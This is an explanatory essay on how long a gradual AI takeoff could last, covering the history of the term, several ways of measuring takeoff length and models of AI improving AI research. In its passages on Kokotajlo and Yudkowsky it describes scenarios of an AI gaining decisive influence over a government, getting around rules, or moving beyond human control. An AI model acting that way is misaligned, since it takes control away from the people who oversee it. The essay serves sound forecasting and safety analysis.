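# Soft AI takeoff: how long a gradual transition could last and how much time it leaves to prepare

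## What a soft takeoff is and why its length matters

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability, or from its first large effects on the world, to ability far beyond that of any human. A soft takeoff, often called "slow" or "gradual", lasts years or decades. A fast takeoff lasts about a year at most, and in the classic version only days or weeks. The length matters because it determines how much time governments, companies and everyone else have to notice the change, try out responses and correct the ones that fail.

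Two milestones usually mark the ends of the period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither has a precise threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions of AGI in use and finds that they differ widely. One requires AI that performs most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires AI that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation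 of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, was 2116, 69 years later. Forecasts have moved since that survey.

Tobias Baumann pointed out in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people. They were superhuman at chess, for example, while they still lacked common sense. An AI that has finally caught up with humans at its worst task will therefore be far ahead of them at most others, so "human-level AI" would mark the end of the transition rather than its beginning. This is one reason to measure the takeoff from AI's first large effects on the world.

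Takeoff length is also different from timelines, which are forecasts of when a given milestone arrives. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the takeoff lasts fifteen years, superintelligence comes in 2043. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the takeoff lasts one year, superintelligence comes in 2046. The end dates are only three years apart, but the transitions would be very different. In the first case, people would spend fifteen years alongside AI that can do most of their work, long enough to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one. In the second, they would have almost two decades of warning, which they might or might not use, but only one year alongside such AI before superintelligence arrived.

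Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in February 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk comes down to this difference. Ten years earlier, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even relative sceptics of the risk often expect AGI within five or ten years, but many of them also expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world. Other disputes follow from this one, such as whether the first country with AGI could impose its will on the rest, which depends on whether a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Cotra also cautioned that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff look longer because it is counted from an earlier point.

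### Where the words come from

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes smart enough to design smarter AI, which designs still smarter AI, and so on up to superintelligence. Each round of redesign might take an afternoon or ten years, so the process need not be fast, despite its name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea in the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* and argued that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

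"Hard takeoff" was in use by 2001, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined it in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* as a mind's passage from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Vinge compared hard and soft takeoffs in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while a soft one would take years, and people might not agree on when it had begun or ended. He called the hard version a very bad thing. According to *AI Takeoff*, a community encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a soft takeoff takes years or decades, and both Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec thought it would be safer and easier to engineer than a hard one.

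The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these two views in 2008, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions build on one another over decades or centuries and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. In the post *Hard Takeoff*, from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that a soft takeoff needs returns to self-improvement that diminish at exactly the right rate, because progress fizzles out if they diminish too quickly and explodes if they diminish too slowly. Yudkowsky called the gap between those outcomes the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought AI unlikely to pass through it.

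The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Bostrom distinguished these speeds because each allows different responses. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a slow takeoff would let governments and other institutions react to new developments, and would let developers test each somewhat more powerful system before building the next. In a fast takeoff, nobody outside the project that takes off has time to do much, so the outcome depends on what happens inside it.

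Later writers have used "slow" to mean years, where it once meant decades. Alexander, in another post on Astral Codex Ten, described a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander and others had been calling this kind of view "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer. In Cotra's 2026 account, the "slow" view also has the world going from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. Bostrom would have classed both as moderate. He said institutions would have time to react in a slow takeoff, but that may not hold for the takeoffs now called slow.

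### Gradual is not the same as slow

Some of the confusion comes from using one word for both a gradual takeoff, which has no sudden jumps, and a slow one, which takes a long time. A quantity that doubles every month grows without jumps, yet it is about 4,000 times larger after a year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson says that even an AI takeoff with no discontinuities could last less than a year.

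Steady progress can also look sudden to the people living through it. To explain a point of Yudkowsky's, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on some benchmark, but the same rate of improvement later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and transforms society.

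Computer Go, the example in *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, shows how much the length of a takeoff can depend on where one starts counting. In 1997 the world's best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old with the help of an eleven-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 one beat the world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The climb to that win took about eighteen years counting from 1997, but six months counting from September 2015. Yudkowsky considers the 2016 program a true discontinuity, so Go is only weak evidence that smooth progress can surprise people.

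If a gradual and a sudden takeoff reach the same level on the same date, the gradual one is at a higher level at every point along the way. Alexander concludes that a "slow" takeoff is in this sense the faster of the two, since it brings large effects sooner. People in a gradual takeoff get earlier warning, but they also have to start coping earlier.

"Soft" sometimes has a third meaning, which concerns who is involved. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik used it for a transition in which AI transforms society in a distributed, continuous way, rather than one in which a single system races ahead. Tomasik suspected that duration mattered less in practice than whether a few developers would control the outcome, in which case one should try to influence them, or whether laws, markets and public opinion would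 shape it too. The three properties often go together, but none guarantees the others. For example, one company could stay ahead for ten years, or many companies could all move fast at once.

### The argument for starting early

Bostrom concluded roughly that a slow takeoff makes early preparation less pressing, writing that most preparations made beforehand "would be rendered obsolete" as better solutions came into view. Tomasik gave one of the earliest clear replies in an essay written in May 2014 and revised until 2019. Tomasik thought a soft takeoff likely and expected the step from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity to take "at least years if not decades". Even so, Tomasik argued, humans would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking, and many uncontrolled intelligence explosions would happen "softly though inexorably". Since the slow approach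 to human level was already under way, Tomasik argued that more people should be working on the problem well in advance.

The stronger claim that ten or twenty years would be too few came not from Tomasik but from later online discussions among people working on AI safety. One side doubted that even a slow takeoff could last more than a decade, and the other replied that even twenty years would not be enough to assume that all would be well. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a soft takeoff could still leave one actor with overwhelming power over everyone else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse then made advance preparation the central theme of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to force decisions much faster than existing institutions were designed to make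 them, with little room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

Put together, these strands make an argument with four premises:

1. A gradual takeoff would probably last no more than a decade or two.
2. That is short beside the time societies need to adapt to changes of this size.
3. Gradualness does not by itself bring a good outcome.
4. Some preparations cannot be left until the takeoff is under way.

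The conclusion is that preparation should start early, even for someone who is confident that the takeoff will be soft.

The premises are different kinds of claims. The length of a takeoff is a forecast about technology and the economy, while the time societies need to adapt is a question about history and how institutions work. The comparison has to account for the size of the change as well as the number of years. The claim about gradualness is needed because someone could otherwise accept that the time is short and still expect a good outcome, trusting that each small step will be easy enough to correct.

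Only the premise that some preparations cannot wait supports the word "early" in the conclusion. Someone could accept the other premises and still side with Bostrom, expecting to do the work better once the takeoff has begun and the problems are easier to see. The argument against waiting rests on lead time, the time between starting a preparation and having it ready to use. Suppose that a takeoff lasts ten years and that a new regulator, or a method for checking an AI system's real goals, takes eight years to build. If people begin when the takeoff begins, they have it for the last two years. If they wait three years to be sure a takeoff is happening, they finish a year after it ends. The argument only needs some very important preparations to have lead times this long.

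The forecast of how long a takeoff will last could also be too short or too long. If a takeoff lasts a century, most institutions can adapt as it happens, and the case for starting now is much weaker. If it lasts two years, the case is stronger, because anything that takes eight years to build must be started at least six years before the takeoff begins to be ready before it ends.

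## Ways to measure how long a takeoff lasts

Whether a gradual takeoff lasts one decade or two depends partly on how it is measured. One can track the years between milestones in AI's abilities, the doublings of world output, the technological progress made each year, or shifts in who holds power. The same takeoff can be short by one measure and long by another, partly because AI's abilities and its effects can grow at different rates. A capability takeoff is the growth of what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, while an impact takeoff is the growth of AI's effects on output, jobs, technology or power.

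### Calendar time between milestones

The simplest method is to choose two milestones and count the years between them. Bostrom's scale runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's forecast runs from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

Calendar years are the right unit for anything people cannot hurry, such as passing a law or training people for a profession. But the milestones are hard to date, because there is no agreed test for whether AI can do a job that no employer has yet given it. Two careful observers could place Davidson's 20 percent mark years apart. Counting years also doesn't show how much happens in them. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some critics of Bostrom's scale would rather measure a takeoff by the work needed to make the AI systems safe, though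 that is harder to observe.

Baumann proposed milestones that do not depend on comparing AI with a human mind. The takeoff would start when autonomous AI systems contribute 10 percent of the world economy and end when they contribute 90 percent. Comparing the time from 10 to 50 percent with the time from 50 to 90 percent would show whether the change was speeding up. This works equally well for one dominant system and for thousands of small ones. It requires separating AI's contribution from that of the people and firms around it, and leaving out ordinary software that makes no decisions of its own. In case capable AI goes unused, Baumann also suggested counting the share of the economy it could take over. That would measure capability rather than impact, and the two could differ widely, as the answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggest.

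### Doublings of output

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on world output instead of milestones in AI's abilities. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. The same should hold at other scales, so that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

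At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, the world passes through a stage of growth far outside modern experience but still well short of the final speed, a stage that a fast takeoff skips. In a passage that a commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* quotes, Christiano says he chose output because it seemed "a good barometer for other transformative effects", including large military advantages.

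Past economic growth has mostly met Christiano's standard for a slow takeoff. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checks estimates of world output since prehistory and finds only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without having previously doubled within 24,000 years, although the records for that period are thin. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so it was also a slow takeoff by this standard.

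A takeoff that counts as "slow" by this test can still be short, however. The test compares the speeds of two doublings and does not measure how long the whole transition takes. An economy that doubles in four years and doubles again in the fifth would pass, and so would one that took half a century to speed up. A slow takeoff in this sense guarantees only about four years of extraordinary growth before the one-year doubling begins.

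*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out another gap. World output may never double in a single year, which the post calls "no takeoff". Read literally, Christiano's definition would class an economy that grew 3 percent a year forever as a fast takeoff, because output would never double within four years. In April 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) gave a slow takeoff a 57 percent chance, but this doesn't show how they would divide the remaining 43 percent between a sudden takeoff and none.

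### Economic time and political time

Baumann instead used economic output to measure time. The world economy currently doubles about every 20 years, so a year of "economic time" is however long it takes to grow by about 3.5 percent. World output quadruples during a takeoff that lasts 40 years of economic time, even if the takeoff is over in five calendar years. The unit doesn't work if the economy stagnates or shrinks.

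"Political time" applies the same idea to changes in power. Ten years of political time contain ten times as much change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and social values as an average year does now. Nobody has an index of such change, and it is unclear how it adds up over time. A century of change moves society a hundred times as far as one year does if the change has a persistent direction, but only about ten times as far if it is a random walk. In a random walk, shifts often undo one another, so the total grows with the square root of time.

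Baumann thought a takeoff could plausibly be fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. Political change might also lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth, or outpace growth when an economy collapses. A takeoff that is long in economic time may still leave little time to prepare. If a century's worth of new industries arrived in fifteen years, a legislature would have only fifteen annual budgets to respond with, unless it also sped up.

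### A fifteen-year takeoff in numbers

An invented example shows how these measures are related. World output is growing at 3 percent a year when the takeoff begins, and the growth rate rises exponentially to 69 percent over the next fifteen years. These rates are continuously compounded, so 69 percent a year means one doubling a year. The growth rate after *t* years is 3 percent multiplied by *e* to the power 0.209*t*, and it doubles about every three years and four months. Adding up the growth over time gives the following path.

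| Years since the start | Growth rate (percent a year) | Output (start = 1) | Years needed to reach this output at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 9 | 20 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 12 | 37 | 5.1 | 54 |
| 15 | 69 | 24 | 106 |

Output grows about 24-fold, as much as it would in 106 years of 3 percent annual growth. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 91 years of economic time at Baumann's rate of one doubling every 20 years. The first four-year doubling ends just after year 10. If the trend continues, the first one-year doubling starts about fourteen and a half years in. Christiano would call this takeoff slow because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts.

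Measured in doublings, half of the growth happens in the last three years. In the first six years, output rises by about 43 percent, compared with 20 percent at the old rate, and people could attribute the difference to a long boom. In a soft takeoff of this kind, most of the time to prepare comes at the start, when the change is least noticeable.

Suppose a government starts building a regulator at the end of year 6, when growth has passed 10 percent and few people can still doubt that something unusual is happening. If the work takes eight years, the regulator opens at the end of year 14, after about 85 of the 106 years' worth of growth has occurred. Someone who waited for proof that the takeoff was slow in Christiano's sense would get it just after year 10, a little over four years before the one-year doubling began.

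The pattern depends on growth accelerating until the end. If shortages of energy or materials held growth at 20 percent from year 9 onwards, much less would happen in each of the later years, and reaching the same output would take almost 21 years instead of 15.

### Years of technological progress per year

Much economic output, such as haircuts and rent, has little to do with how powerful AI has become. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure the speed of progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar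 year would then bring. The claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade uses the same unit.

Cotra sketches three answers. In the fast one, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to far beyond human ability within months, while physical technology barely speeds up. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

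In the slow picture, AI also improves AI, but the feedback becomes strong only once machines also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Physical technology therefore starts to accelerate before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and the change is more gradual, though it still happens within years. In the picture with no takeoff, which Cotra attributes to most sceptics of AI risk, automated science speeds up research modestly or only keeps it from slowing down.

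Cotra fixes the starting date at 2028 in all three pictures to make them comparable. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect automated science to arrive later and to follow more acceleration.

This measure is better than output for questions about power, since a country with weapons from a century ahead could defeat a richer rival. But it is much harder to apply, because nobody publishes an index of technological progress across all these fields, and nobody knows what people working at the old pace would have invented by 2200. AI might also pursue different inventions, so that its progress matched no date on the human path. And in Cotra's fast picture, physical technology looks almost normal until AI is already far beyond human control. Cotra notes that a chart of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly over the same years. The physical measure better represents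 what people outside AI companies would experience, but they could get a warning only from the chart of cognitive abilities.

### Whether output would show a takeoff in time

Economic output may not reveal a takeoff until it is well under way. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely raises total output. By the time it is large enough to show up in the total, it may be close to transforming everything. A takeoff could therefore be fast when measured by output even if the technology advanced slowly.

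Christiano answered with a simple model. Suppose AI and people do interchangeable work, so that world output is the sum of what each produces, and AI's output triples every year. If people produce one unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. Because this four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so the takeoff would be fast.

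In the same reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with almost all of it in cases near the dividing line. If people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, AI begins to raise output earlier and the takeoff is slower. If most AI systems work on improving AI while few people do, progress could accelerate when AI's total labour equals that of millions of workers rather than billions. Christiano also expected that the same takeoff would count as fast under some reasonable ways of valuing AI research and slow under others, so the line between four years and one year is less sharp than it looks.

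In a September 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that world output would show a takeoff. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, in large part because of regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, so an AI that does it in an hour adds little while approval still takes years. He made the same argument about aircraft and houses. He expected output to leave its trend only once an AI could get around the rules, and by then it would be too late to respond.

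Christiano replied that there was plenty left to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. As a test, he proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that growth on that scale, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted, but he did not rule out such growth himself. Christiano acknowledged the awkward fact that Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended.

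Kokotajlo objects that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, matters more than the acceleration of output and may come years before it. Raising the output of the whole world takes cheap AI, new factories and wide adoption, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain decisive influence over a government. Kokotajlo imagined a world where impressive AI products and growing alarm give people years of warning, but slow adoption keeps growth at 3 percent until it jumps to 300 percent. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. The reverse case would count as slow, even though a very expensive AI takes the world past the point of no return with little warning, because the AI costs so much to use that the economy then speeds up only gradually.

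Kokotajlo used European colonial expansion as a historical example of control passing before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to be near its old trend. A critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then, since Britain's population had been growing by 0.39 percent a year since 1500, compared with 0.14 percent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. Control could still pass first, but the objection is a reason to look at the countries and companies furthest ahead, where an acceleration would show up before it reached the world total.

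Even if AI does raise production in time, measured growth also depends on which prices are used to value output. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass, three units of each, at a dollar a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and people make fifteen units of it, while apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50. If the change took a year, it would count as a one-year doubling of output only at the old prices.

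When a revolution makes something very cheap, growth figures based on recent prices give it little weight and mainly reflect the parts of the economy that the revolution has not reached. Since 1996, the official US figures have used a chained method, which combines prices from neighbouring years and would show about twofold growth in the example. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, so a smooth record of past growth is still poor evidence that technology has advanced smoothly, or that AI will.

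In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that better price data cannot fully solve this. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Then people invent string quartets, and the supply of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a rising share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music. AI that invented many new kinds of goods could have the same effect on a much larger scale, transforming people's lives while measured growth stayed modest.

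The example shows what could happen, not how likely it is. Trammell also considers it entirely possible that robots that can build more robots would produce explosive growth in the official figures. But if even a complete transformation could happen without unusual growth in those figures, ordinary growth doesn't rule out that a takeoff is under way.

### What output is still useful for

High growth is much stronger evidence for a takeoff than low growth is against one. If world output grew by 20 percent a year for several years because of AI, hardly anyone could deny that a takeoff was happening. Such growth would fit Christiano's prediction and count against Yudkowsky's expectation that output would stay on trend. Unlike Cotra's years of progress or Baumann's political time, output is a measure that governments already collect and that bettors can agree in advance to use for settling a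 disagreement.

Trammell tentatively accepts that output growth may also be a fair measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention. The 106 years of growth in the fifteen-year example are therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much economic change people would have to absorb. For other questions Trammell would use other measures, such as energy consumption to track how quickly civilisation uses up its available resources.

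Economic output is a poor guide to when preparation should begin, because growth could still look ordinary when the preparations are already needed. AI capabilities and their rate of improvement give earlier warning.

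## How fast AI can improve when AI does the research

AI's abilities give early warning only if they grow in visible steps, and Christiano expects them to. He argues that whenever someone can build an impressive system, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, ships, computers and chess programs all improved this way. If AI follows the same pattern, AI that makes researchers a little faster will come before AI that makes them much faster, and both will come before AI that needs no human researchers.

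Yudkowsky replied that some inventions had no earlier version that was slightly worse but still useful. The Wright brothers did not enlarge an aircraft that could almost fly, and the Hiroshima bomb was not a bigger copy of an earlier bomb. His main example is evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. AI companies might likewise scale up their models many times with modest results, then scale them up once more and get something entirely different.

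Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their use of technology, so a small change could greatly increase an ability that had never mattered before. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and they are unlikely to overlook an easy change that makes their product ten times better. Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing selected humans for building nuclear plants either, but brains adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were general enough to do it.

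Historical comparisons like these can support either side. More direct evidence is that by 2026 AI could clearly do part of AI research but not all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People still worked alongside the AI, so partial automation did come first, as Christiano expected, but this doesn't show how long the partial stage will last.

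Yudkowsky also objected that a smooth change in a system's design can abruptly change what it does. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. Whether AI research has a similar threshold depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next.

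### The feedback loop

To improve an AI system, researchers pick an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment on computer chips, interpret the result and build what works into the next model. AI can take over some of these steps, starting with writing the code. If the next model is more capable, or does the same work on fewer chips, this has the same effect as hiring better researchers or more of them. The next improvement comes sooner, and the cycle repeats.

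The cycle slows partly because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The cycle also slows because experiments need computing power, and a company cannot copy chips the way it copies software.

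Alexander illustrates the uncertainty with a person who can edit his own brain. Suppose his first breakthrough takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The next breakthrough might take longer because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the gains in intelligence to repeatedly outweigh the increasing difficulty.

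### A small number with a large effect

A simple equation describes this contest. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when it runs that software. With the number of chips and human researchers held fixed and AI doing essentially all of the research, the growth rate of *S* is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S* to the power (*a* − *b*)

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. The number *a* measures the gain from extra research labour. It equals 1 if doubling the AI research staff doubles the pace of discovery, and is less than 1 if some of the new researchers duplicate one another's work. The number *b* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *S* takes less time than the last if *a* is larger than *b*, and more time if *b* is larger.

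Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the previous one.

| *a* − *b* | First doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 21 | 121 |

Nobody knows how much *S* must grow to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If it must grow about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, the takeoff lasts three years in the first case and ten in the last. In the first case, the equation also implies that all later doublings, no matter how many there are, would together take less than one more year. Physical limits would have to end the process before then.

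Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction is therefore right about where the process ends up, but misleading about the first thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. These take 58 months if *a* − *b* is 0.01 and 62 months if it is −0.01. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and fades in the second, but people living through the first five years could hardly tell the two apart. The soft takeoff "keyhole" that Yudkowsky described in 2008 is wider for a limited amount of improvement than for an unlimited amount.

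Researchers usually estimate the ratio of *a* to *b*, which they call the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If it is above one, progress speeds up on its own. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of software quality by the past growth rate of research effort. The table shows estimates Tadepalli collected, and one of Tadepalli's own, for the computing power needed to run language models. The last column applies the worked example to each central estimate, assuming *a* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

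| Software studied | Returns to research | Range | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 34 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 38 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 123 |

Only the chess estimate gives a takeoff of about ten years, but most of the ranges extend below one. Duplicated effort would bring the results closer together. If *a* is 0.5, for example, the chess estimate gives about seven years instead of ten.

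None of these estimates can easily separate how much research staff and computing power each contributed to past progress, because the two grew together. If computing power contributed more than the estimates assume, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the table suggests.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson forecast how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The forecast came from one of the first detailed models of this process, built for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model counts a task as one AI can do only if organisations that made automating it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The model therefore measures a capability takeoff.

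Davidson first estimated the distance between these two points in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 percent of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times as much seemed plausible. The length of the takeoff depends more on this gap than on any other assumption.

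Davidson then estimated how long it would take to cross the gap. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, and crossing would take around eight years. Accounting more carefully for the obstacles to spending money quickly lengthened this to 12 years. Letting AI speed up work on software, chips and the rest of the economy cut it to five. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median fell to about three years, partly because very large gaps are incompatible with AGI being easy to build.

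The takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of these runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's own estimates, adjusted for what the model leaves out, covered a wider range. Davidson gave a 20 percent chance that the takeoff would take less than about ten months, a 50 percent chance of less than three years, a 20 percent chance of more than ten years and a 10 percent chance of more than 20. Davidson expected superintelligence within another year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

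So even in 2023, a takeoff of a decade or more was the less likely case in a model built around gradual progress. Much of the model's speed comes from the feedback loop, since the same gap takes five years to cross with AI's help and 12 without it. The model is now mainly of historical interest, because its median date for AGI was 2043 and computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed.

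### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

Later models describe in more detail what happens once AI does most or all AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. The first ends when AI can replace all of a leading company's programmers. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stops.

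The second stage depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once coding is automated, a company can write far more experiments than it has chips to run, so speeding up coding further helps less and less. Better taste helps because the company learns more from each experiment. The third stage depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

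With the median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten would take 13 years. But in 38 percent of the model's runs the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent each takes at most about 70 percent as long as the one before. At 70 percent, ten doublings would take about 19 months if the first again took six.

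Takeoff is faster in the full model than taste alone would make it, because computing power also rises. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of runs and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design and production, and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. By November 2026, many forecasts had moved further towards a short takeoff.

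How quickly AI acquires research taste is the crucial input to the model and one of the least certain. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on measures of other skills. Taste may be harder to learn than those skills, because it takes months to find out whether a research decision was good. If so, the second and third stages would both be longer. Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of AGI, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact values of the inputs.

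### How far software could go on existing chips

Other researchers have asked what would happen if a company fully automated AI research and got no more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated how much AI would improve as a result. Their estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to research, how much AI researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and how far software is from its limits.

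Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such a loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, when both chips and software were improving. Passing the three-year mark could therefore mean a large acceleration that stops well short of superintelligence.

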